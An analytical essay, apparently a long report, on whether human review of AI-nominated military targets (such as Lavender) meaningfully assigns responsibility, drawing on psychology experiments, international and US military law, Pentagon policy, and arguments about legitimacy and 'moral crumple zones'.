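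Results elsewhere are mixed. Kneer and Christen cite experiments in which people judged AI systems less harshly than humans, and others in which they judged them at least as harshly. They also cite Feier and colleagues, who found that superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to a machine than by delegating to a person. This finding is hard to reconcile with the general's higher rating, and the details of each story probably matter a good deal.

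Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people select a cause when several events in a chain contributed to a harm. They collected judgments of causality, blame and foreseeability for harms in which an AI system played a part. A reviewer's signed and dated approval would be easy to select as the cause, but no published experiment appears to have asked observers about a person who approves targets that software has nominated.

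### Measuring whether people feel responsible

In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of an action and its consequences. Because people tend to flatter themselves when asked about it directly, researchers also measure it indirectly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a study of officer cadets who could obey or refuse orders, the true delay was 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when, for instance, a magnetic pulse to the brain moves their finger, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

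Not everyone accepts this. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* describes research in which the delay between two events seemed shorter when one caused the other, even when the experimenters controlled for intention. If that is right, the estimates measure how people perceive cause and effect, which may not match how responsible they feel.

*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to people under orders. Participants could give another volunteer painful electric shocks for money. In some rounds they chose freely, and in others an experimenter told them what to do. The 39 civilian students gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they obeyed (d = 0.61). The 38 junior cadets gave similarly long estimates in both conditions. When they chose freely, their estimates were longer than the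 civilians' (d = 0.66), which suggests a weaker sense of agency, as if a free choice felt more like an order to them.

A second experiment compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. Only the senior cadets showed the civilian pattern (d = 0.60). Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which stresses personal accountability, may restore the sense of agency. They did not follow the same cadets over time, so the senior cadets might have been a different sort of person to begin with. However, the junior cadets who later left the military had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, which counts against that explanation.

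Two findings matter for a reviewer, if the method measures what it is supposed to. A low-ranking analyst may feel little more agency when she decides for herself than when she follows an order, so telling her that the choice is hers may not change much. In the first experiment, the brain's response to the tone, which sounded when the shock did or did not arrive, was about a quarter weaker under orders, in both cadets and civilians. Caspar and colleagues take this to mean that people process the results of their actions less when they obey. The same may have been true of the Lavender officers, if the software's output felt to them like an order.

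### Drone operators with an AI adviser

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a reviewer's job. In this small study, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. In each case they read how many enemies were present and the risk to civilians, allies and infrastructure, then decided whether to attack. They had either 15 seconds or 4. In some rounds an AI system gave a recommendation after they had read the details. After deciding, they saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

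Participants' average responsibility rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. The partial eta squared was 0.25, meaning that the AI accounted for a quarter of the variation left after the other factors in the analysis. That is a large effect by the usual conventions, but the average fell only 6 points on a scale spanning 200 points, and participants with the AI adviser still felt strongly responsible. Cutting the time from 15 seconds to 4 lowered the average from 73.3 to 70.8 (partial eta squared 0.18).

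Someone with only 4 seconds has less chance to notice a mistake, so it is reasonable for her to feel less responsible. Participants who felt less responsible for how they used the AI's advice had less reason to, because they still had all their information and made the decision themselves.

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI. Their analysis of decisions does not show this, because only the type of case significantly affected how often participants attacked. However, that rate could also stay the same if the advice pushed some decisions towards attacking and others away from it. In an earlier experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets received advice from either an aggressive or a cautious AI. The advice influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases, and they again rated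 themselves less responsible with either adviser. Their sense of agency on the indirect measure was higher in the difficult cases. It seems that people can feel closely involved in a decision and still say they are less responsible for it.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes the pessimists' view that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care to prevent mistakes. Six points on a questionnaire are weak evidence for this view. Salatino and colleagues did not measure whether the people whose sense of responsibility fell furthest also checked less, which would be necessary to test it.

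### Blame, control and moral injury

An operator's score of 69 and an observer's score of 70 are not directly comparable, because the scales and situations differ. Still, the results suggest that operators feel somewhat less responsible when a machine is involved, while observers still blame the operator heavily and mostly excuse the machine.

How much harm blaming the reviewer does depends on how much control she had. Public blame might correct a reviewer who had good photographs and half an hour and still blames the software. If observers put as much blame on a reviewer who had only a score and 20 seconds, they are unfair to her and learn nothing about who set that time limit, so the next reviewer will work under the same conditions.

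*Who is controlling whom?*, which examines human control of AI in security, warns that people who keep the final decision may become "moral scapegoats" for the system's mistakes. It suggests that this could be the "moral price" of better decisions overall. This trade-off makes sense only if the decisions do improve. A reviewer who catches hardly any errors takes the blame with almost no benefit to the people on the target list.

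The reviewer may also blame herself. Moral injury is the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong, or of having failed to prevent it. Devitt lists it among the dangers for people who work with AI in targeting. She also warns that operators may have the opposite reaction and become detached from what they are doing. She wants armed forces to notice when staff feel too responsible for a system in which they played a small part.

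Moral injury does not require fault. Kneer and Christen describe a careful driver who is blameless for the damage caused when her wheel comes off without warning. If she killed a child, she might still be miserable about it for years. A reviewer's distress could also come late. Salatino's participants rated their responsibility right after a simulated attack, in which nobody had died. A real reviewer might feel very little on the day and learn from a newspaper months later that the building was a school. If her army doesn't assess the damage, she may never find out and so never feel that distress.

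Drone crews are the obvious comparison for reviewers. *Remote battlefields, real wounds* treats the psychological burden as specific to each crew position. The pilot, for example, releases the weapon once someone has authorised it. A reviewer neither flies the aircraft nor fires, and she may handle dozens of targets in a shift, so findings about pilots may not apply to her. There appear to be no published figures on moral injury among people who review targets nominated by machines.

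### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

Participants in these studies read a short story or play through a simulation, then rate how responsible someone is. Members of a court martial hear witnesses, apply a legal definition and must be convinced that the accused committed a particular offence. The court that acquitted the radar-aircraft captain after the Black Hawk shootdown might well have rated him as highly responsible. The ratings are less useful for predicting verdicts than for predicting how newspapers, voters and members of Congress might react, and those people can put pressure on the officers who decide whether to bring charges.

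Driving is also a poor model for targeting in some ways. Most people know what it's like to drive and can imagine hitting the brake, but few know what a targeting officer sees on her screen. They may assume she was watching the building when she was actually reading a database entry. A driver is supposed to avoid killing anyone, whereas a reviewer's job includes approving strikes meant to kill legitimate targets. And observers may care less about foreign victims in wartime than about a pedestrian in their own town.

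In a direct test, researchers would tell participants about a strike that killed a family after software wrongly marked their home as a target, and would vary only the review from one version of the story to another. Participants would rate how responsible the reviewer, the commander, the official who set the software's threshold and the company that made the software were.

| Version of the story | If blame follows control | If the reviewer is a crumple zone |
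|---|---|---|
| No reviewer; nominations go straight to the commander | Commander, official and company get most of the blame | Same |
| Reviewer has recent photographs and 30 minutes | Reviewer gets a large share | Same |
| Reviewer has a name, a score and 20 seconds | Reviewer gets little; the others get nearly as much as with no reviewer | Reviewer gets nearly as much as with 30 minutes; the others get less than with no reviewer |

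Half the participants should read how the review worked, and half should read only that somebody approved the target, because the public often knows no more than that. If people blame the reviewer much less when they learn she had 20 seconds, the problem is mostly secrecy, and publishing the conditions of review would help her. If they still blame her heavily, they are blaming her for holding the position, regardless of what she could have done in it.

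To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about this many people in each group:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect as large as the one Kneer and Christen found for the general in their study (0.65) would take about 37 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.3, a more cautious assumption, would take about 175 per group, or 1,050 across all six groups. That is not much more than Awad and colleagues had in their first study.

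The other half of the experiment needs real analysts or cadets to review nominations under the long and the short conditions. They would rate their own responsibility on the same scale as the observers, once before learning whether the target was wrong and once after. Observers would then judge those same decisions. Comparing the ratings would show how much the two groups differ, and whether the difference grows as the reviewer's control shrinks. Researchers could not learn much about moral injury this way, since no ethical experiment can make somebody believe for months that she helped to kill a family. They would have to follow serving reviewers over several years. Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to the structured interviews in which specialists talk through a difficult decision, and an armed force could start asking these questions now.

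## What a sign-off does to legal responsibility

The same approval can make a reviewer guilty of neglecting her duty but not of a war crime, because courts apply different definitions under different bodies of law.

Suppose a lieutenant reviews targets nominated by software that her army has tested and formally approved. In the tests, 95 per cent of nominations were right. The written procedure requires her to confirm each one with recent photographs, but she has to clear 200 in a shift, which leaves about two minutes for each. One afternoon the software nominates a house as a command post. She sees a high score and a phone linked to militants, does not open the photographs, and signs. A colonel authorises a strike that evening because she has approved the target, and the strike kills a family of seven. The phone had belonged to a previous tenant. If she had spent ten minutes on the photographs,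 she would have seen children playing in the yard.

### Who has to verify a target

The main duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, but the Red Cross and many governments regard this duty as customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified it.

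It is debatable whether the lieutenant plans or decides anything. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, writes that Israeli analysts review Lavender's recommendations and sometimes pass them on, while a commander makes the final decision. If only the final decision counts, Article 57 covers the colonel but not the lieutenant. Switzerland took an even narrower view when it ratified the Protocol, declaring that these duties applied only to officers commanding a battalion or a larger unit. It withdrew the declaration in 2005.

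Oddly, the narrow reading would make the colonel the only person with a legal duty to verify the house, and he would carry it out by relying on somebody who has no such duty. It also gives no weight to the word "plan". *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes a phase of the American targeting process for identifying, validating and prioritising targets. This is the lieutenant's work. The wider reading is therefore more convincing where nobody after the reviewer looks at the evidence. An analyst who only supplies a photograph to somebody else's planning team has a better claim to fall outside the article.

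In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) apply the duty to take precautions to such software. They argue that it already takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, contrary to the common view that it merely helps people decide. This, they say, could keep people from any meaningful part in decisions that have legal consequences. Their case study is the reported Israeli practice, so it depends partly on claims that outsiders cannot check. But the legal point holds even if the reports exaggerate. The duty to verify targets falls on people, and if software has done most of the planning, the reviewer may be the first person able to fulfil it.

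If Article 57 covers the lieutenant, she must do everything feasible, which governments usually take to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. She could not study the photographs in two minutes, so she may have done all that was feasible for her. What was feasible for the army is a separate question, because it could have assigned more reviewers or attacked fewer houses that day. Nobody in the house was about to fire on anyone, so the hurry came from the army's own plan. If an army could use its own schedule as an excuse, it could make any check infeasible by allowing too little time for it.

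### When it is reasonable to rely on software

Lawyers usually judge the colonel by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. This standard leaves commanders a good deal of room for judgement and is best known from the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm that is excessive for the expected military advantage.

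Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, applied much the same test to the Minab strike. He told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output that went into it (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Commanders have always relied on reports they could not check themselves, so relying on software isn't unreasonable in itself. Lyngaas adds that the commander or his advisers have to know where the information comes from.

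They also need to know what the software is bad at. Suppose the army tested the lieutenant's system on 1,000 nominations, 900 of them vehicles and 100 of them houses. If it was right about 880 of the vehicles and 70 of the houses, it was 95 per cent accurate overall but wrong about 30 per cent of the houses. A colonel who knew only the overall figure would trust the system far too much when it nominated a house. Andersin wants commanders to understand these systems better and to allow enough time for verification, and this example shows why they need both.

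Dorsey criticises the assumption that errors in such software hardly matter because a person will correct them. In the hypothetical, the colonel relies on the lieutenant's check, she relies on the army's approval of the software, and nobody has looked at the house. Whether the colonel's reliance was reasonable depends largely on whether he knew about the two minutes. If he set the quota himself, he can hardly claim to have believed that she studied the photographs.

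The standard could also weaken over time. If most commanders come to act on a score and a quick approval, a defence lawyer can argue that a reasonable commander does the same. Dorsey warns of decisions that are "algorithmically justified" but still break the law. Judges can guard against a weaker standard by asking what a commander ought to have found out about the software, not only what other commanders usually do.

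### War crimes

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. The lieutenant meant the strike to happen, but she believed the house was a command post. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it means she lacked the mental state the crime requires. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A person can therefore be acquitted because of a careless belief if it was genuine, although judges may doubt that anyone sincerely held a very unreasonable one. The colonel and the crew that fired have the same defence.

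The lieutenant's position would be less secure if recklessness were enough. A reckless person foresees that a bad result may follow and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent one fails to foresee what she should have. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which, according to the Red Cross's commentary, includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted that view in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

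The International Criminal Court has been stricter. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, its appeals judges held in 2014 that where a crime depends on foreseeing a result, the accused must have been virtually certain of that result. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which sets the court's mental requirement for crimes, applies "unless otherwise provided", and some lawyers read this as leaving room for a lower standard. That argument is difficult to apply to attacks on civilians, because the Statute's definition of that crime uses the word "intentionally".

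Suppose the lieutenant knew that the software was wrong one time in twenty. That is far from virtual certainty, but a prosecutor who needed to prove only recklessness could argue that she accepted a one-in-twenty chance of killing innocent people. She would reply that every form of targeting carries some risk and that her superiors had judged this one acceptable. The case against her would be much stronger if something about this particular house had worried her and she had signed anyway. A prosecutor would also have a stronger case against an official who had seen the separate figure for houses and still allowed only two minutes for each.

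That official's case is harder. If 200 nominations go forward in a shift and the check catches almost nothing, about ten of the approved targets will be wrong. He does not know which ten, but he can be virtually certain that there will be some. The Rome Statute treats a person as intending a result if he knows that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, so one could argue that he intends to attack civilians. But every commander in a long war knows that some of his strikes will hit the wrong people, and the law does not treat all of them as war criminals. Prosecutors also have to prove that civilians were the object of a particular attack. These objections would probably defeat the charge. Criminal law therefore deals much better with individual attacks than with a policy about how many errors to accept.

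The UN mission's phrase about Minab, "beyond negligence", described a state's failure to verify a target. It does not establish that anyone was criminally reckless, because a court would need evidence of what a particular person had in mind.

### Command responsibility

Under the Rome Statute, a commander can be guilty of crimes that forces under his effective control commit if he knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The words "should have known" mean that a commander can be convicted for carelessness, which is not enough to convict a subordinate.

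However, the colonel is liable as a commander only if somebody under him committed a crime. The lieutenant made an honest mistake and the crew followed an apparently lawful order, so neither did. The software cannot commit a crime and is not a subordinate in the legal sense. The colonel therefore cannot be convicted as a commander, even if he was careless. He could be convicted if the lieutenant had known that a family lived in the house and the colonel had ignored signs that she approved anything put in front of her. He could also be guilty in his own right for ordering the attack, but the prosecutor would have to prove his intent, and he has the same defence of mistake as the lieutenant.

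The doctrine also applies only within a chain of command. The official who bought the software did not command the lieutenant, and neither did the engineers who trained it. The Rome Statute has a separate rule for civilian superiors, but it also requires a crime by their subordinates. This rule is harder to satisfy than the one for military commanders, because the superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and carelessness isn't enough.

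### Military discipline

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code, makes it an offence for a service member to be derelict in her duties. A prosecutor must show that she had a duty, that she knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that she failed to perform it, either wilfully or through negligence. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances.

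The lieutenant had a written duty to confirm the target with recent photographs, and the computer's log shows that she never opened them. A court-martial can convict her of dereliction without proof that she foresaw any danger to a family or that the strike broke the law of war. Her superiors can instead give her a lesser punishment or a letter of reprimand, which is much easier. American military law also punishes negligent homicide. The Air Force brought that charge against a fighter pilot after the Black Hawk shootdown and later dropped it. Causing a death is harder to prove than leaving a file unopened, particularly when several other people acted between her approval and the strike.

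She would point to the two minutes in her defense. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which explains the code, someone who fails through ineptitude is not derelict. The Manual's example is a recruit who tries hard at rifle training but does not qualify. A reviewer who honestly could not keep up might make a similar argument. But this lieutenant signed without trying to open the photographs, and her approval implied that she had followed the procedure.

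A reviewer's defense depends a good deal on whether the quota was put in writing. If it appears in an order, she can show that her superiors gave her two duties that nobody could perform together. If an officer only shouted for more targets, investigators will find a rule that she broke and no record of why. She is partly at fault in both cases, but she can easily show how small her share was only if the order was written.

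The people who bought and built the software may have had no comparable rule to break. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 memo. Congress's investigative arm, the GAO, later asked officials on ten military AI projects how far they followed them. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously once in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the document as a memo and not a department instruction. It is much harder to punish an official for departing from advice than a lieutenant for skipping a compulsory step. The GAO's sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some of those were at an early stage.

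A superior who knew that nobody could follow the procedure at that pace may also have neglected his duty to supervise, and his rank does not exempt him from Article 92. But a prosecutor would have to show what he knew and that a careful officer would have allowed more time. That is much less clear-cut than showing that a file was never opened.

### The responsibility of the state

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, contains the same rule. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, even if no individual is guilty.

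In the hypothetical, the claim would be that the army did not do everything feasible to verify the house. The claim is strong because the army had the photographs in its own files and no urgent reason to attack that evening. But not every wrong strike makes the state responsible. If careful analysts had spent a day on the house and the photographs had shown nothing unusual, the army might have killed the same family without breaching Article 57.

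The lieutenant's sign-off matters least for state responsibility. The state is responsible for both her conduct and the colonel's, so it makes no difference which of them made the mistake. The state might offer her approval as proof that it verified the target, but once it became known that her review took two minutes, the approval would help the claimants at least as much as the state.

Getting anything from the state is difficult. An international court generally needs the state's consent to hear a case, and a foreign government is usually immune when families sue it in their own country's courts. Just Security notes that states must repress grave breaches and suppress other violations, but that the laws of war leave them wide discretion over how to investigate. Critics have accused states of too readily calling an incident an accident when a systemic problem caused it. Even if a government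 pays, the money comes from its treasury, and the officer who set the quota may keep his post.

| Body of law | What someone must prove | The lieutenant | The colonel | The official who set the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes | Intent and knowledge, or on some views recklessness | Not guilty: honest mistake | Not guilty, if he also believed it | Probably not guilty; most exposed if recklessness counts |
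| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the superior knew or should have known of | Not applicable | Fails: no underlying crime | Fails, for the same reason |
| Military discipline | Neglect of a duty | Likely: unopened photographs | Possible, if he knew about the pace | Possible, but harder to prove |
| State responsibility | A breach by the army as a whole | No personal penalty | No personal penalty | No personal penalty |

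In this case nobody is guilty of a war crime, the state may owe compensation that nobody can make it pay, and the lieutenant is the easiest person for a disciplinary officer to punish. This is the legal form of a moral crumple zone. Nobody has to plan this result, which comes from applying together rules that each have a sensible purpose. The analysis predicts where the law makes punishment easy, but the military has often chosen not to punish.

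### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but it does not define "appropriate". The flexibility has some merit, since a crew defending a ship from missiles can't deliberate as long as a planner choosing a building to strike. But the directive sets no minimum review time that the lieutenant could demand.

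The directive may not cover her software. It excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes one that identifies potential targets, cues them to an operator or ranks those already selected, as long as an operator still selects what to attack. The directive therefore covers a drone that marks targets on its operator's screen, but probably not a separate planning program that marks the same targets, unless lawyers treat the program and the weapon it feeds as a single system. Some of the uncertainty extends beyond decision support. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains of a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

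If the directive does apply, the level of senior review depends on whether a person selects the targets. New autonomous weapons generally need senior officials' approval before development and again before use, while purely semi-autonomous ones are exempt from this review. The definition of target selection does not specify how much evidence the person must see, so a two-minute check could be enough to keep a system exempt, even if the check catches few errors.

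Other parts of the directive would help the lieutenant if they covered her. They require that relevant staff be able to audit the technology and its data sources, and that operators have an interface they can readily understand. A screen that showed the age of the phone record might have made her hesitate. The directive also requires people who authorise or direct the use of these weapons to act with "appropriate care", a duty that could apply to the colonel.

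The rules were under revision in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted, but no revised text appears to be public.

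The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes possible future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. If such a system carried out strikes unless somebody objected, the lieutenant's silence would permit an attack, as her signature does now. She could still be derelict, because neglect includes failing to act, but there might be no record of whether she had looked at the target. The doctrine acknowledges that such systems raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

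### Whether commanders are already responsible

Hegseth gave the Pentagon's usual answer to these worries when he told a Senate committee, as Lyngaas reports, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." On this argument, existing law already makes commanders responsible for attacks, whatever tools they use, so they cannot shift the blame to software. The argument has considerable merit. Commanders have power over time limits and staffing that reviewers lack, and a duty that does not mention a particular technology will not become outdated when the technology does. Senator Mike Rounds says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on AI can be outdated six months after it is written.

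The weakness is that "responsible" can mean having a duty or being liable to a penalty. Existing law clearly gives the colonel duties. But in the hypothetical he is not guilty of a war crime, command responsibility does not apply, and he faces discipline only if an investigator establishes what he knew about the lieutenant's two-minute review. Under the presidential memorandum, which goes somewhat further, commanders, directors and heads of agencies remain "responsible and accountable" at every level. That wording could apply to the head of an agency that keeps a target database, if someone enforced it.

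The Pentagon's own statement is also less favourable to reviewers than the argument suggests. An official told CNN, and later NOTUS, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", which puts the operator alongside the commander. The directive defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or a weapon system, which may not include a lieutenant at a planning screen. But the statement refers to any AI tool, so she probably counts as an operator under it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved a draft law in June that would require "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a phrase that also leaves open which human is responsible.

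If commanders carry the responsibility, those investigating the strike on the house should ask the colonel how long he believed each check took, and ask whoever set the quota why he chose 200. They should be able to penalise either of them if his answer shows carelessness, even if the lieutenant broke a rule. The law already permits such an inquiry, but the army involved would normally decide whether to hold one.

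## Whether a sign-off makes the decision legitimate

If the army punishes the lieutenant for signing without opening the photographs, it holds her accountable for the approval. Punishing her doesn't settle whether her approval gave anyone the right to bomb the house. Armed forces tend to offer a single signature as proof both that somebody will answer for the strike and that the strike was legitimate.

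### Answering for a decision without the right to make it

People often answer for things they had no right to do. A man who forges his neighbour's signature on a contract is answerable for it because he had no right to sign. People can also have the right to make a decision without having to answer for it. Jurors in an American court have the right to acquit, and nobody can punish them for it or make them explain it.

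A reviewer's signature can make her answerable for a strike without making the strike any more legitimate. To hold her answerable, the army needs only a rule that whoever signs must answer for the target, and it could apply that rule to an officer who signed without reviewing the target at all. The signature can make the strike legitimate only if it shows that somebody considered the target properly.

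It would be hard to regard a power to kill as legitimate if nobody ever had to answer for it, because nobody could correct its misuse. An army is therefore right to want a named person to sign off, but the sign-off alone isn't enough to make the decision legitimate.

Being legitimate is also different from being correct. A mob has no right to hang a man for murder, even if he is guilty, while a court that convicts an innocent person after a fair trial still had the authority to decide the case. Similarly, a reviewer's check may be worthless even if the strike kills a real militant, or careful even if it kills a family.

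*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person in an automated process, including correcting errors, slowing the process down and protecting jobs. A person in an "accountability role" ensures that somebody is liable. One in a "justificatory role" can give reasons to those the decision affects. One in a "stand-in role" only shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it works. Crootof and colleagues think it may be fair to hold a person responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, which is close to the conditions of control. The same person can fill several roles, so it is easy to mistake success in one for success in another. An army that can name the reviewer has filled the accountability role, but it may not know whether she corrected anything.

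### The argument against the sign-off

The case against treating the sign-off as a source of legitimacy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision to kill is legitimate only if someone entitled to make it judged this particular target.
2. Armed forces say that this judgment happens when the reviewer signs off.
3. The reviewer could not judge the target.
4. Her sign-off therefore gives the decision no legitimacy.

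This conclusion applies only to the sign-off. To show that the strike itself was illegitimate, a critic would also have to establish that nobody else judged the target. A commander who studied the evidence himself after an empty review might have made the judgment that the reviewer did not.

Whether a reviewer could judge a target depends on the time, information and authority the reviewer had. B., the officer who described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, plainly could not, whereas an analyst with recent photographs, half an hour and a working veto could. The argument therefore applies only to some reviews, and an army that claims its own are exempt has to show that its reviewers were able to judge.

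It is more debatable whether anyone has to judge each target. A soldier in a firefight shoots at figures in enemy uniform without considering them one by one, and few people think this illegitimate. But he can learn most of what he needs to know from the uniform and the incoming fire, whereas a militant asleep at home looks like any other sleeping man. If nothing visible marks a man as a target, somebody has to find out about him individually.

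In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar, who researches international law at the University of Aberdeen, reaches a similar conclusion based on the care that soldiers owe civilians. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons. Villar objects that this red line seems to treat a human's authorisation as the central safeguard. She distinguishes control, which includes being able to step in in time, from judgment, which means assessing whether a target is lawful in its circumstances.

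Villar's argument starts from due care. When a target's status is ambiguous, soldiers can verify it only if they understand the context. For example, a civilian who takes part in fighting loses legal protection only while doing so, so someone has to know what he is doing now. Targeting software builds profiles from features that proved statistically useful but may have no legal importance. It presents anyone who shares those features as ready for attack, without establishing what that person is currently doing. The reviewer receives the result without the context that gave the data meaning. Villar concludes that the reviewer cannot exercise due care, and that approval only creates the appearance of it.

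Villar uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's perception that a war's purpose and conduct are right, and she thinks armed forces use these systems partly to win that approval. A visible human reviewer may help them do so, since Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. But if legitimacy is a perception, an army whose public believes in the review does have it, and only the care is illusory. Her argument works better if legitimacy means the right to decide, because an army that owed civilians due care and did not exercise it had no right to attack, whatever the public thought.

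Villar also overstates what a target profile does. She accepts that people can judge for themselves when software merely displays information, but a profile doesn't prevent a reviewer from looking at the photographs as well. The quota prevented the lieutenant from doing so. An analyst's written report also includes some facts and leaves out others. The important difference is that the reviewer can ring the analyst and ask why he thinks the house is a command post, while there may be no explanation a lawyer would recognise for the output of a model that has combined thousands of correlations. A machine-made profile therefore makes a target harder to judge and increases the need for other evidence, but a reviewer who gets that evidence can still judge.

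### When the check protects the system

Some critics think a sign-off without real scrutiny does harm because it makes a bad system look acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, mostly about civil government, and found that people generally cannot do the checks these policies require. The policies then falsely reassure officials that faulty software is safe, and shift blame from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who use it.

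In one of Green's examples, police in Detroit arrested a man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the detectives could have been more thorough, but he thinks the people who chose such a system are more responsible for the arrest.

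Green also notes that agencies describe the same software in two ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered public concern by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. An army does much the same if it buys targeting software because the software outperforms analysts, then calls it just a tool after a bad strike.

Courts have made a similar mistake. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a score that predicts reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to consult the score if it isn't allowed to change the sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion doesn't resolve the court's own doubts about its accuracy. An army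 can partly answer this objection, because its software can suggest whom to examine even if analysts then judge independently, but this answer only works if the analysts do examine those people.

Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, police forces and welfare offices, so it may not apply to trained analysts. He also mentions a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Crootof and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state used software to accuse people of benefit fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. If the two groups of cases were similar, review cut the error rate by more than half, but the rate was still too high for this to be a legitimate way to accuse people of fraud.

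Green also argues that even excellent reviewers make an unjust policy easier to defend. A perfect reviewer of Lavender's names would have made sure that each man was a militant, but she would have had no say over how many civilians the army was willing to kill with him. Her work would still have made the strikes look more respectable.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if a person is there only to rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. In one of his cases, border police search airline passengers that an algorithm has picked out. European border guards have about 12 seconds to assess a traveller, and Wagner thinks it very unlikely that an officer would ignore the algorithm, partly because the police also use the searches to test it. The officer is personally liable for mistakes, while the developers are not.

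Wagner gives seven signs of quasi-automation. Most are shortages, such as too little time, training, information or authority, but one is that the operator carries a lot of liability. Combined with the shortages, high liability suggests quasi-automation because the operator is then of little use to the organisation except as someone to blame. Surgeons also carry a lot of liability, but they do much more than approve decisions already made.

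Crootof and colleagues explain why an organisation might want such a person. Teachers in Houston successfully challenged software that rated their work, arguing that they could not find out how it reached its ratings. An employer that has a person make the final decision is harder to challenge in this way, even if that person simply follows the software. Families in a war zone can seldom bring a procedural challenge, but a reviewer's signature may still discourage journalists and legislators from asking how the army chose its targets.

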